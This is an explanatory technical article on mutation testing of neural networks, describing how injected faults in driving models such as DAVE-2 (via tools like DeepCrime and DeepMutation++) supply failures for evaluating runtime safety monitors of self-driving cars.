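# Mutation testing of deep learning systems as a source of failures for evaluating safety monitors

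## Mutation testing, driving networks and safety monitors

Mutation testing is a software engineering technique for measuring how good a set of tests is. Testers deliberately put small faults into copies of a program, run the tests on each copy, and count how many faulty copies the tests detect. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace the idea to a 1971 student paper. Researchers have since applied it to neural networks by putting faults into either the training data or the network itself.

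Researchers working on self-driving cars have found a second use for mutation testing. Some experimental cars are steered by a neural network, and engineers want to add a safety monitor, a component that monitors the network while the car drives and raises an alarm when it predicts a failure. Testing the monitor requires failures, but a well-trained network produces very few. Researchers therefore damage the network, let it drive in a simulator until the car leaves the road, and check whether the monitor raised the alarm in time.

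In what follows, a *fault* is a defect in the data, the training program or the network. A *failure* is an observed bad driving outcome, here the car leaving the road. A fault may or may not lead to a failure.

### Killing mutants

The function below caps a car's speed at the limit, and lowers the limit by 20 when the road is both wet and dark.

```
def safe_speed(speed, limit, wet, dark):
    if wet and dark:
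        limit = limit - 20
    if speed > limit:
        speed = limit
    return speed
```

A *mutation operator* is a rule for making one kind of change to a program, and a *mutant* is the faulty copy that results. An operator that swaps logical connectives turns `wet and dark` into `wet or dark` (Jia and Harman also use this swap as an example). One that swaps plus and minus produces `limit + 20`, and one that loosens comparisons produces `speed >= limit`.

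Suppose the test set holds a single test, in which a car is doing 100 under a limit of 80 on a wet road in the dark. The original program returns the right answer, 60. The `limit + 20` mutant returns 100, and because this differs from the original's output, testers say that the test has *killed* the mutant. The `or` mutant also returns 60, so it survives, which shows that the test set lacks a test for a road that is wet but light. Adding that test would kill the mutant, since the original would return 80 and the mutant 60.

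The `>=` mutant will survive any added test. It behaves differently from the original only when the speed equals the limit, and then it sets the speed to the value it already has. Testers call this an *equivalent mutant*. No algorithm can find all such mutants, because whether two programs always give the same output is undecidable in general, and sorting them out usually takes human effort.

The *mutation score* is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of mutants that are not equivalent. In this example, the score is 1/2 with the first test alone and 1 with both tests. A score of 1 means that the tests detect every fault the chosen operators produced, but they may still miss mistakes that programmers really make.

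### Two hypotheses

The early literature relied on two hypotheses to argue from artificial faults to real ones, and *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) stated both precisely. Let $P$ be the program, $f$ the function it should compute, and $D$ a finite set of test inputs. Agreement between $P$ and $f$ on all of $D$ does not prove that $P$ is correct. Budd and colleagues aimed for the weaker conclusion that $P$ is either correct or "pathological", meaning that its author was not a competent programmer with a good understanding of the task.

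The *competent programmer hypothesis* is the claim that such a programmer's work is either correct or close to a correct program. Write $\Phi$ for the set of programs close to $P$. The test data then has to meet two conditions:

1. $P(x) = f(x)$ for every $x$ in $D$.
2. Every $Q$ in $\Phi$ either computes the same function as $P$ or gives a different answer from $P$ on some $x$ in $D$.

If both conditions hold and the programmer was competent, $P$ must be correct. Suppose the correct program is some neighbour $Q$. Both $P$ and $Q$ agree with $f$ on all of $D$, so they agree with each other there. By condition 2 they then compute the same function, so $P$ is also correct.

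The neighbourhood $\Phi$ is too large for testers to run the tests on every program in it, so they use a small subset, the mutants, each of which differs from $P$ by a single simple change. The *coupling effect* is the claim that this subset is enough, because test data that distinguishes a program from all its simple mutants will also distinguish it from nearly all the more complicated faulty versions. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) introduced the term in *Hints on Test Data Selection* and recommended the effect as a way of saving work.

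Mutation testing depends on both hypotheses. Under the competent programmer hypothesis, a faulty program differs only slightly from a correct one. Under the coupling effect, a few simple mutants can represent the other faulty versions nearby. Neither hypothesis is a theorem. Budd and colleagues proved a version of the coupling effect for a restricted class of decision tables, but they also found a pair of tables just outside that class for which it fails. Experimental support for the coupling effect is good for conventional software, but *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) lists its validation for driving systems among the open problems.

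### A network that steers

Much of the research on monitors uses one driving model, DAVE-2, built by a team at the chip maker NVIDIA. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) mounted three cameras behind a car's windscreen and recorded video together with the human driver's steering. They had about 72 hours of this data by late March 2016. They used it to train a network with nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable parameters to produce a steering command from a single camera image. Training adjusted the parameters to reduce the average squared difference between the network's command and the desired one. The network learned only from the human steering, and nobody programmed it to detect lane markings or road edges. On a typical drive near the company's office in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane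 changes and turns from one road into another.

In the simplified form that concerns monitor research, the model is a function that takes an image of, say, 140 by 320 pixels and returns a steering angle between −25 and +25 degrees, where zero is straight ahead.

Shin separates end-to-end models like DAVE-2 from module-based systems such as Apollo and Autoware, which divide the work between perception, prediction, planning and control, and he considers module-based systems more relevant to industry. NVIDIA later renamed DAVE-2 to PilotNet and suggested using such a network as one part of a car's driving system, alongside other sensors and maps. Results on DAVE-2 are therefore about a small, self-contained lane-keeping system. Researchers still use it because its design is public and they can train it themselves.

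Human drivers mostly keep to their lane, so the training recordings contain few images of a car in a bad position. A network trained only on these recordings has no examples of how to recover, and Bojarski and colleagues found that a car it steered would slowly drift off the road. They added images shifted sideways or rotated, each with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds.

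The drift builds up because each steering command affects the next image the network receives. A slightly wrong command puts the car in a slightly wrong place, and the network has to steer from an image taken there. At 30 miles an hour, a car pointing one degree away from the direction of its lane moves sideways by about 23 centimetres every second. One such error hardly matters if the next command corrects it, but if the following commands repeat it, the car is a metre off course in just over four seconds.

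This is also why one cannot find failures by checking steering angles image by image. Stocco and Calzana (2019) point out in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* that the best angle for a new scene is generally unknown, and that even if it were known, it would be hard to decide how large a deviation counts as an error. For example, the best angle for a bend depends on the speed. They count a misbehaviour only when the whole car breaks one of its requirements because of the network's outputs.

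To observe such failures, researchers need a *closed-loop* simulation, in which each command changes the next image. NVIDIA's team built one from recorded video, warping each frame to show the view from wherever the network had steered the virtual car. When the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the program counted a human intervention and put the car back.

Stocco and Calzana worked instead with a simulator from the online-course company Udacity, which uses a game engine to draw the scene for each position of the car. In training mode, a person drives while the simulator records images and steering; in autonomous mode, a network drives. They added a third track to the two that came with the simulator, along with rain, snow, fog and a cycle of day and night. They also added a failure detector. The engine registers every contact between the car and another object, and the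 detector counts contact with anything other than the road as a crash or a departure from the road. After a failure, the program puts the car back in a safe position and the run continues, so a single lap can yield many failures.

### What a monitor needs

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, describe safety monitors as components that check for violations of safety properties during operation and trigger corrective action. In a car, that action might be handing control to the driver or bringing the vehicle to a safe state. They argue that testing before release is not enough, partly because nobody can test every image a camera might deliver, and partly because neural networks can be wrong with high confidence, so a network's output is a poor guide to whether it is about to fail.

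A safety monitor can raise a false alarm or fail to warn before a failure. False alarms are easy to measure by letting the unmutated model drive in conditions its training covered (a *nominal run*) and counting the alarms. Missed failures are harder to measure because the usual metric, *recall*, is the fraction of failures that the monitor predicted, which is undefined when there are no failures.

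The public Udacity driving images contain no crashes or departures from the road, so Stocco and Calzana could not use them as a source of failures. They had also deliberately trained their own models well enough to drive several laps of each track without incident. To produce failures, they tested these models, which had learned to drive in the simulator's default conditions, in rain, snow, fog and darkness. This yielded 765 labelled crashes and departures from the road.

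### Unfamiliar weather and badly built models

Weather of this sort is only one cause of failure in driving models. The international standard for such hazards, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or SOTIF, covers the risk from "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in what engineers specified or in how well the system performs. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) uses an earlier edition of SOTIF to divide the causes of failure into *external unknown conditions* and *internal uncertain conditions*. External unknown conditions are rare or unexpected features of the environment that the model's training gave it no information about, such as an unfamiliar type of road or weather. They belong to the wider class of *out-of-distribution* conditions, which differ from those in the training data. Internal uncertain conditions are defects that developers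 introduced while building the model, such as inadequate training data or a poor choice of architecture or training settings.

External and internal failures are not sharply distinct. A model that has only driven in sunshine and fails in snow could also be described as having inadequate training data. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* presents SOTIF as largely a search for "triggering conditions", features of a driving scenario that bring out an insufficiency of the system. On that view, most failures have both an external and an internal cause. Experiments can still distinguish the two kinds of failure by where they happen. If the car leaves a sunny road of the kind it trained on, the weather does not explain the failure.

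Bad weather cannot test a monitor for failures of that sort. Many monitors examine only the camera image and raise an alarm when it looks unlike the training images. Snow sets off the alarm, but a sunny road looks equally familiar whether the driving model is good or bad. A monitor could therefore get a perfect score on a test set of snow and fog just by recognizing the weather. Ferreira and colleagues note that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous, and they want evaluators to grade monitors on detecting wrong predictions instead of unfamiliar inputs.

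Stocco and colleagues describe a faulty version of DAVE-2 that, driving in sunshine, missed a right-hand bend and went straight on. The score of an image-only monitor crossed the alarm threshold only after the car had left the track. The problem is probably less severe in other cases, because bad steering takes the car to unusual positions from which the road also looks unusual, but the monitor may still detect this late.

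### From grading tests to grading monitors

Mutants can supply failures for evaluating safety monitors. Stocco and colleagues tested faulty versions of DAVE-2 in sunshine. These were made with DeepCrime, a mutation tool whose operators imitate real mistakes by neural network developers. They discarded the mutants that failed consistently from the start. The remaining ones produced about two thirds of the study's 349 failures in 20 laps, or more than eleven per lap. The rest came from 51 laps in bad weather, at a little over two per lap.

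The speed-limit example used mutants to evaluate the test set, whose score rose with each mutant killed. Here, mutants are used to evaluate the monitor, and each failure of a mutant is a test case for it. The metric is recall instead of the mutation score.

Evaluating a safety monitor requires mutants that drive tolerably for a while and then fail, so a mutant that is useful for testing may not be suitable. A mutant that steers half a degree differently from the original may count as killed, but if the car still completes its lap, the monitor has no failure to predict. A mutant that swerves off the road at once is easy to kill but equally useless here, because it leaves no period of ordinary driving in which the monitor could warn of the failure.

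Using mutants to evaluate monitors also needs a different justification from using them to evaluate test sets. Jahangirova, in *Mutation Testing of Deep Learning Systems*, states the assumption that researchers carried over from conventional software, that the ability to expose artificial faults translates into the ability to expose real ones. The corresponding claim for monitors would be that a monitor that warns before mutants fail will also warn before models containing developers' genuine mistakes fail. The coupling effect does not support this claim, even if it holds for driving systems, because it concerns test sets, which expose a mutant by comparing it with the original model. A monitor on the road has no original for comparison and must judge whether the car is about to leave the road from the images, internal activity or outputs of a single, possibly faulty model.

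## Faults injected before training

*DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) presents a tool of the same name, whose mutation operators are based on records of real mistakes. The tool changes the training data or the training program, then retrains the network. These are called *pre-training operators* because they introduce the fault before training starts. The earlier tool DeepMutation could already delete or mislabel training data, but its designers did not base its operators on reported faults.

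### From reported mistakes to operators

The largest of DeepCrime's three sources is *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, by Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019). They read 1,059 documents from Stack Overflow and GitHub, of which only 149 described a fault specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners added 226 more descriptions, and the team sorted all 375 into 92 types.

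The interviews revealed different mistakes from those found on the websites. One of the most common faults on the websites was an array of numbers with the wrong shape, which usually stops the program with an error message. A shortage of training data came up 14 times in the interviews and never on the websites, while wrong labels came up 12 times in the interviews and once on the websites. The researchers explain that developers cannot usually solve such problems by posting a question. When the team surveyed 21 other developers, 95% had encountered problems with training data, the highest share for any category. Without the interviews, the taxonomy would have had no entry for a shortage of training data, a fault that DeepCrime imitates by deleting part of the training set.

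The other two sources are studies of program bugs. *An Empirical Study on TensorFlow Program Bugs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) collected 175 bugs in programs that use TensorFlow, Google's library for building neural networks. *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (Islam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) covered five such libraries and found that most bugs arose while developers were preparing data.

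Two of DeepCrime's three designers assessed this material. They first dropped every fault that inevitably crashes the program, because any test would kill a mutant with such a fault, so the mutant could not be used to measure the quality of the tests. Such faults are useless for evaluating monitors too, since a program that crashes during training produces no network that could drive. This filter removes many faults. In the collection by Zhang and colleagues, 112 of the 175 bugs showed up as errors or crashes and only 40 as poor accuracy or other unexpected output.

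The assessors divided the 149 website documents between them. Each described the remaining faults in a few words and proposed operators to imitate them, and they discussed the cases where one of them was unsure. For the interviews, they compared their proposals on 49 tags, the short labels that summarize what interviewees reported, and agreed on 42 (86%). For five tags, one assessor proposed an operator and the other thought no operator could imitate the fault. For the other two, the proposals differed slightly, for instance between deleting any layer of the network and deleting only a dropout layer. They settled all seven in a meeting. The agreement rate is little evidence of how consistently they assessed the website documents, most of which probably had a single reader.

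Of the 35 operators, 27 came from the taxonomy, five from the study by Islam and colleagues, and three from the study by Zhang and colleagues. The designers built 24 of them into the tool, and *DeepCrime: from Real Faults to Mutation Testing Tool for Deep Learning* (2023) still gives that number. Ten of the other eleven change the network's layers, for example by removing a layer. Such a change requires further changes in neighbouring layers and can crash the program.

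The eleventh missing operator would remove data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training images. DeepCrime cannot yet inject this fault, although its effect on steering is better documented than that of most other faults. Bojarski and colleagues augmented DAVE-2's training data with shifted and rotated images, and without them the car drifted off the road.

Another gap is preprocessing, the conversion of raw data into the form the network expects. Missing preprocessing is the most frequent entry in the taxonomy, with 33 occurrences, but none of the 35 operators imitates it, probably because the right steps depend heavily on the application. The developer of a driving model, for example, might forget to scale the brightness values or might feed in the colours in the wrong order. One developer told Humbatova and colleagues about a similar bug, in which the program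 loaded its data in the wrong order and ran without reporting an error.

### What the operators change

The parameters that training adjusts are mostly *weights*, numbers that determine how strongly each artificial neuron influences the next. After each small batch of images, an *optimiser* changes them to lower the *loss*, the measure of the network's error, and the *learning rate* sets the size of each change. One pass through all the images is an *epoch*. In Keras, the library that DeepCrime supports, two lines can start all this:

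```
model.compile(loss="mse", optimizer="adam")
model.fit(images, angles, batch_size=64, epochs=50)
```

Here `mse` stands for mean squared error and `adam` is a widely used optimiser. DeepCrime searches the program for calls like these and either replaces a value or inserts a call to one of its own functions, which leaves an ordinary training program with a mistake in it. It might replace 50 with 25 so that training is too brief. For a shortage of data, it inserts a call to a function that shortens `images` and `angles` before training.

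The 24 operators fall into eight groups. Humbatova and colleagues compared the mutants with the original model on recorded images and did not test them in driving, so the effects on steering described below are inferences from how training works.

One of the five operators that alter training data gives some of the examples wrong labels, as careless annotators do. In a driving model the label is the human driver's steering angle, so wrong labels might come from a faulty sensor or a recording in which images and angles are out of sync. The network then learns from contradictory examples and will probably steer unsteadily or too weakly.

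*Hyperparameters* are settings that the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs. Reducing the number of epochs imitates the mistake of stopping training too early. A driving model trained too briefly may handle straights and gentle bends, which make up most of a recording, but turn too little in sharp bends. Developers also get the learning rate wrong. One interviewee in the taxonomy found that changing it by one or two orders of magnitude affected accuracy by up to 10% to 15%.

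*Activation functions.* Each neuron applies an activation function to its summed input. Non-linear activation functions let the network represent more than weighted sums. One operator makes a single layer linear, as if the developer had forgotten its activation function. The other layers can probably make up for this. If every layer were linear, the steering angle would be a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the network could hardly follow a lane marking that moves around in the image.

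*Regularisation* methods keep a network from memorising its training images. Dropout, one such method, switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, and a mutation operator changes this share. If the share is too low, a car may drive well from positions like those in the recording but badly from others. If it is too high, the network may learn to steer only crudely.

One mutation operator replaces the rule that generates a network's initial weights. Unsuitable initial weights can make training unstable or stall it. A driving model whose training has stalled outputs nearly the same steering angle for every image, so the car will leave the road at the first real bend.

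*Loss function.* The single operator in this group replaces the loss function, simulating a developer's choice of one that does not fit the goal. For a steering model, squared error weights a ten-degree mistake a hundred times as heavily as a one-degree mistake. Absolute error weights it only ten times as heavily, so training puts less emphasis on getting a few sharp bends right. Other loss functions in Keras are meant for classification and can make a steering model useless.

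*Optimiser.* This fault is the choice of an unsuitable optimiser, such as Adam where plain gradient descent would have worked better. If the new optimiser converges more slowly and the number of epochs stays the same, the model is undertrained. Of the developers in the taxonomy's survey who had met such a fault, three quarters rated it minor and none rated it critical.

*Validation.* Developers usually hold back some images to check the network's progress during training. The last operator removes this validation set, which should affect the steering only if the program uses the checks for something, such as deciding when to stop training.

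Humbatova and colleagues could apply 15 of the 24 operators to a DAVE-2-type driving model. They trained the original and each mutant 20 times and used a statistical test to decide whether their average errors on the training images differed. The table shows how many operators in each group had at least one setting that produced a killed mutant.

| Group | Operators in the tool | Tried on the driving model | Produced a killed mutant |
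|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Hyperparameters | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Activation functions | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Regularisation | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Weights | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Loss function | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Optimiser | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Validation | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All the killed driving mutants came from seven operators in four groups, so a collection of them is less varied than the list of operators suggests. The mistakes that the other operators imitate could still harm a driving model, even though none of their mutants were killed. For operators that change a layer, the researchers picked one layer at random, and changing a different layer might have had more effect. They also tested average error, which can stay nearly constant while the network gets worse at a few images of one difficult bend, and errors on those images may be enough to take the car off the road.

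### Operators that expect classes

Several of the training data operators were designed for networks that sort inputs into classes, such as the digits 0 to 9. A driving model outputs a number on a continuous scale, so DeepCrime first sorts the angles into three artificial classes. With $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of all angles $y$ in the training data, the classes are

$$y \le -\sigma, \qquad -\sigma < y < \sigma, \qquad y \ge \sigma.$$

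On a road that bends both ways, the three classes roughly correspond to a clear turn one way, driving more or less straight, and a clear turn the other way. If $\sigma$ is 8 degrees, an image with an angle of 7.9 degrees counts as straight and one with 8.1 degrees counts as a turn, although the two may be successive frames of the same bend.

These classes allow the operator for wrong labels to work on steering data. The operator relabels part of one class as another. Unless the user specifies a class, it relabels part of the most common one, which in a typical recording is driving straight on. The training set killed the driving mutants when the relabelled share was 18.75% or more. At 18.75%, the fault was so mild that any single image was very unlikely to expose it.

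The operator that makes output classes overlap finds the two largest classes, duplicates some of the data in the larger one, and gives the copies the label of the other class. In a digit classifier's training data, the same handwritten shape would then appear as both a 1 and a 7. In steering data, the same image of a straight road would appear once with an angle near zero and once with the angle of a turn.

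A classifier trained on such data becomes unsure which class is right, but a network trained on squared error learns a compromise. Suppose that the correct angle for a straight road is 0, that the copies have the label $\theta$, and that the operator copies a share $q$ of the images. If the network cannot tell the copied images from the others, it does best to output the angle $a$ that minimizes

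$$a^2 + q\,(a-\theta)^2, \qquad \text{which is} \qquad a = \frac{q\,\theta}{1+q}.$$

With $\theta$ at 10 degrees and half of the images copied, the model steers 3.3 degrees to one side on a straight road. With 3% copied, the error is about 0.3 degrees. In the experiment, the settings that produced killed driving mutants started at about 3% and covered almost the whole range. The operator therefore changes the steering model, but the fault becomes a constant pull to one side, which "overlapping classes" no longer describes well. The closest real mistake would be a steering sensor that is sometimes off-centre.

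The operator for unbalanced data removes examples from classes that are already rare, which in a driving data set should be the turns. None of its settings produced a killed driving mutant, although one would expect training on fewer turns to be among the most damaging faults for a car. The turns may make up too little of the data to change the average error much, in which case the statistical test would miss a mutant that could be very useful for testing monitors.

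The operator that deletes training data uses the three classes only to remove the same proportion from each. Operators that change the learning rate, the number of epochs or the optimiser do not need classes and work on a steering model without modification.

### Searching for a setting

Most operators need a setting, such as the share of images to delete or the name of the new loss function. If the user gives none, DeepCrime can search for settings that produce non-trivial mutants that a data set can kill. A mutant is *trivial* if nearly every input exposes it, which makes it a poor test.

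For settings on a scale, DeepCrime uses binary search to find the boundary between mutants that are killed and mutants that survive. It tries the most extreme value first. If the resulting mutant is killed, it tries the middle of the range, then keeps halving the part that must contain the boundary. It stops when the remaining range is narrow enough, which for shares of the data means five percentage points. This works only if the damage grows steadily along the scale. Deleting more data should do more harm, but a larger batch size may be better or worse than a smaller one. For batch size, the researchers therefore tried a quarter, half, double and four times the original value.

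For settings that come from a list, such as the optimisers in Keras, the tool tries every entry. Some operators use two lists, such as layers and activation functions. In their experiments, Humbatova and colleagues picked the layer at random and tried every activation function on it.

Binary search moves towards the mildest fault detectable with the data. Mutants with such faults are the most useful for grading a test set, because a test that kills a mild mutant usually also kills the extreme versions. For evaluating a monitor, however, this fault may be too weak to make the car leave the road. More suitable settings could lie anywhere between the mildest detectable setting and the most extreme one, and the search tries only a few values in that range.

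### Deleting driving images

One operator deletes part of the training data. It was applied to a driving model trained for 50 epochs on 9,792 images, each with a steering angle. The search covered shares of the data to delete, from just above zero to 99%. Humbatova and colleagues report that the mutant was killed across 87% of this range.

| Share deleted | Images left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98 | killed |
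| 49.5% | 4,945 | killed |
| 24.8% | 7,368 | killed |
| 12.4% | 8,580 | killed |
| 6.2% | 9,186 | survived |
| 9.3% | 8,883 | survived |

At each step, DeepCrime removes the images, leaves the rest of the program unchanged and trains the network from scratch 20 times. Suppose the training data starts with 7,792 images of the car going more or less straight, 1,000 of left turns and 1,000 of right turns. Deleting 49.5% leaves about 3,935 images of driving straight and 505 of each kind of turn, so the mutant has less data of every kind but in the same proportions.

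After six steps there are 120 trained networks, 80 of which belong to the four killed mutants, 20 for each setting. Networks with the same setting share a fault but have different weights, because training involves chance, so they may fail at different places on a track. In a simulator, the networks trained on 98 images will probably leave the road almost immediately, and those trained on 8,580 may complete every lap. The two settings in between look more promising for evaluating a monitor.

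This operator only loosely imitates a real shortage of data. Successive frames of a driving video look almost alike, so if the deleted images are scattered over the recording, the remaining frames still cover every part of the road. A developer with too little data is more likely to have no images of a whole situation, such as a sharp right-hand bend. Deleting all the images of such a bend would also make a better test for a monitor, because the car would drive normally until it reached one.

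The mutant also trains for less time. With 64 images per batch, the original model gets 153 weight updates per epoch, or 7,650 in 50 epochs. The mutant with 4,945 images gets only 3,900. Some of the harm from deleting half of the images may therefore come from shorter training, which a developer with a small data set could make up for by training for more epochs.

### The cost of retraining

Humbatova and colleagues trained the driving model 20 times at each of 101 settings, or 2,020 times in total. Across all five systems in their study, they ran 13,400 trainings. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) cite two comparisons with tools that alter a network after training. In one, a post-training tool generated mutants about 61 times faster than DeepCrime. In the other, post-training mutation was about 150 times faster.

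Researchers can avoid some of this training by reusing the 850 trained mutants that DeepCrime's designers published, but these cover only the settings the designers chose. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, searched the collection for faulty models on which to test automatic repair tools. They excluded faults in the training data, which such tools do not address, and for models that predict numbers they wanted a loss between 1.5 and 5 times the original's. For the driving model, only mutants with a changed loss function or optimiser met these conditions, and none with a changed learning rate or number of epochs did. Moderately damaged driving models may therefore be hard to find even in a large collection. Kim and colleagues then left the two selected driving mutants out of the repair experiments because a single experiment would have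 taken more than 48 hours.

### One fault at a time

Each DeepCrime mutant contains one fault, produced by one operator with one setting. Ahmed and colleagues point out that real faulty programs often combine mistakes in preprocessing, network design and training settings, and that one cannot tell from an operator's design whether its mutants behave like such combinations.

Kim and colleagues built their benchmark from 58 faulty models that other researchers had collected, keeping the nine whose faults they could reproduce and whose fixes clearly improved the model. Seven of the nine had more than one type of fault, and one had five: the wrong optimiser, loss function, batch size, activation function and number of epochs.

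These figures probably overstate the problem for professional driving software. All nine models came from Stack Overflow, and one of the site's experts told the taxonomy's interviewers that it mostly gets "sort of beginner questions". The figures also depend on how researchers identify faults, which is usually by comparing the faulty program with its corrected version. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), for example, assigns two fault types to a correction that changes both the last layer's activation function and the loss function. But a programmer fixing a model may change things that were not wrong. For seven of the nine models, Kim and colleagues also found other fixes that worked at least as well as the known one, so there may be no single correct list of a program's faults.

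Injecting one fault at a time leaves out cases that matter for evaluating a monitor. A driving model trained on slightly too few images for slightly too few epochs might leave the road, even though neither fault alone would cause a failure. Faults can also mask each other, as when a developer makes up for a low learning rate by training longer.

Researchers could apply two operators to the same program, but the number of mutants grows quickly. The 15 operators that worked on the driving model form 105 pairs. With one setting per pair and 20 trainings per mutant, testing every pair would take 2,100 trainings, more than Humbatova and colleagues needed for their whole search over single faults in this model.

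## Faults injected after training: weights, predictions and messages

Post-training operators damage a finished model by changing its weights, so researchers can make any number of mutants from one trained driving model without retraining. Researchers can also disturb the network while it computes a steering command, or alter the data that one part of a driving system sends to another. How long a fault lasts depends on where it is injected. A changed weight stays changed for the whole drive, a disturbance during prediction may affect a single image, and a fault in a message can start and stop at chosen times.

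### From DeepMutation to DeepMutation++

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, proposed eight pre-training and eight post-training operators. Five of the pre-training operators duplicate, mislabel, delete or reorder training data, or add noise to it. The other three remove a layer, add a layer, or remove a layer's activation functions. The post-training operators avoid retraining the model for every mutant. Ma and colleagues compare them to tools for conventional software that change compiled code to avoid compiling every mutant.

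Ma and colleagues state that their operators are meant to measure the quality of test data and do not directly simulate human faults. For several pre-training operators, they do describe a matching developer mistake, such as forgetting an activation function. The post-training operators have no such counterpart, since developers do not edit single weights by hand.

They tried the operators on three image classifiers, making 50 mutants with each weight or neuron operator and changing 1% of the weights or neurons in each mutant. Test sets that covered all classes evenly got higher mutation scores than sets of the same size drawn mostly from one class, as expected of better tests.

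Shen, Wan and Chen published a similar tool, MuNN, in the same year. *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems* (Jahangirova and Tonella, 2019) lists its five operators: deleting an input neuron, deleting a hidden neuron, changing weights, changing biases (the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums) and replacing an activation function. Shen, Wan and Chen deleted between one and 20 neurons from digit classifiers. They also changed weights and biases in 20 combinations of how many to change and by how much. They ran each mutant ten times to allow for chance, but measured only the loss of accuracy and did not say how large a loss kills a mutant. Much of MuNN duplicates DeepMutation, because deleting a neuron has the same effect as cancelling its influence on later layers.

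*DeepMutation++* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) presents the successor to DeepMutation, which has only post-training operators. Some are for recurrent networks, which process sequences such as speech. Eight are for *feedforward* networks such as DAVE-2, where signals pass once through the layers from input to output.

| Operator | Change to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Multiplies selected weights by random factors, mostly near 1 |
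| Weight shuffling | Rearranges the incoming weights of a neuron |
| Neuron blocking | Sets a neuron's outgoing weights to zero |
| Sign inversion | Reverses the sign of a neuron's summed input |
| Neuron switching | Exchanges two neurons in the same layer |
| Layer removal | Deletes a layer |
| Layer addition | Inserts an activation layer |
| Layer duplication | Inserts a copy of a layer |

The first five operators take a *ratio*, the share of weights or neurons to change. With a ratio of 0.01, Gaussian noise changes about 2,500 of the 250,000 weights in a network the size of DAVE-2. The three operators that act on layers take no ratio and pick a layer at random. Removal works only on layers whose input and output have the same shape. In *MuFF*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) found that only dropout layers met this condition. Dropout layers do nothing after training, so removing one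 doesn't change the network's predictions.

### Blocking one of three neurons

Suppose the last layer before the steering output has three neurons. Their outputs are $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, and the steering angle in degrees, positive to the right, is

$$a = 4h_1 - 4h_2 + h_3 - 1.$$

Each neuron uses the activation function ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The summed input of neuron 1 is 2 on images of right-hand bends and −1 on all others, so $h_1$ is 2 in right-hand bends and 0 elsewhere. Neuron 2 responds to left-hand bends in the same way. Neuron 3 outputs 1 on every image.

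The operator blocks neuron 1 by replacing its outgoing weight, 4, with 0. In a right-hand bend, the original steers $4\times2 - 4\times0 + 1 - 1 = 8$ degrees to the right, while the mutant steers $0\times2 - 4\times0 + 1 - 1 = 0$ degrees. The table compares this with other mutations of the same layer.

| Mutation | Straight road | Right-hand bend | Left-hand bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | −8 |
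| Neuron 1 blocked | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Neuron 2 blocked | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 blocked | −1 | 7 | −9 |
| Neuron 1 inverted | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 switched | 0 | −8 | 8 |

With neuron 1 blocked, the car drives exactly as before until the first right-hand bend, where it goes straight on. This would be a very good mutant for evaluating a monitor. Blocking neuron 3 produces a constant pull of one degree to the left. The car may never leave the road, because the camera images will show it drifting off-centre and the network may correct the drift.

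Inverting neuron 1 does more damage than blocking it. In a right-hand bend, the neuron's sum becomes −2, so ReLU sets its output to 0 where the neuron should respond. Everywhere else the sum becomes 1, so the neuron steers the car to the right on straight roads and makes it turn left less sharply.

In a real driving model, many neurons usually contribute to each turn, so blocking one may have no visible effect, and blocking a random 5% may degrade the steering everywhere instead of removing one skill.

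### How strong a fault to inject

According to *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023), DeepMutation++ first drops any mutant whose accuracy is below 90% of the original model's, then any that gets more than 20% of the test inputs wrong. If the original classifies 98% of images correctly, a mutant must classify at least 88.2% correctly to pass the first filter. The user can change this threshold, but Kim and colleagues consider it hard to set by hand, because a poor choice can eliminate every mutant or leave only mutants that no test can kill.

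Measuring a steering model's accuracy in this sense requires choosing how far a command may deviate and still count as correct. Even then, a filter based on average accuracy poorly predicts how a mutant will drive. Suppose right-hand bends make up 8% of the recorded images. The mutant with neuron 1 blocked is then correct on 92% of images and passes the 90% threshold, although its car will leave the road at the first right-hand bend. If the recording came from a track where such bends made up 15% of the images, the filter would discard the same mutant, and a monitor evaluation would lose a useful failure.

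Jahangirova and Tonella measured how strong several operators have to be for tests to kill the resulting mutants of a driving model. They used their own versions of the operators and 5,514 images from the Udacity simulator. The table gives the lowest strength at which the full test set killed the mutant and the strength at which every test set they tried killed it, including the easiest ones.

| Operator | Killed by the full test set | Killed by every test set |
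|---|---|---|
| Weight shuffling | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Sign inversion | 0.5% | 1% |
| Neuron blocking | 0.5% | 5% |
| Neuron switching | 5% | 10% |
| Gaussian noise | 25% | 50% |

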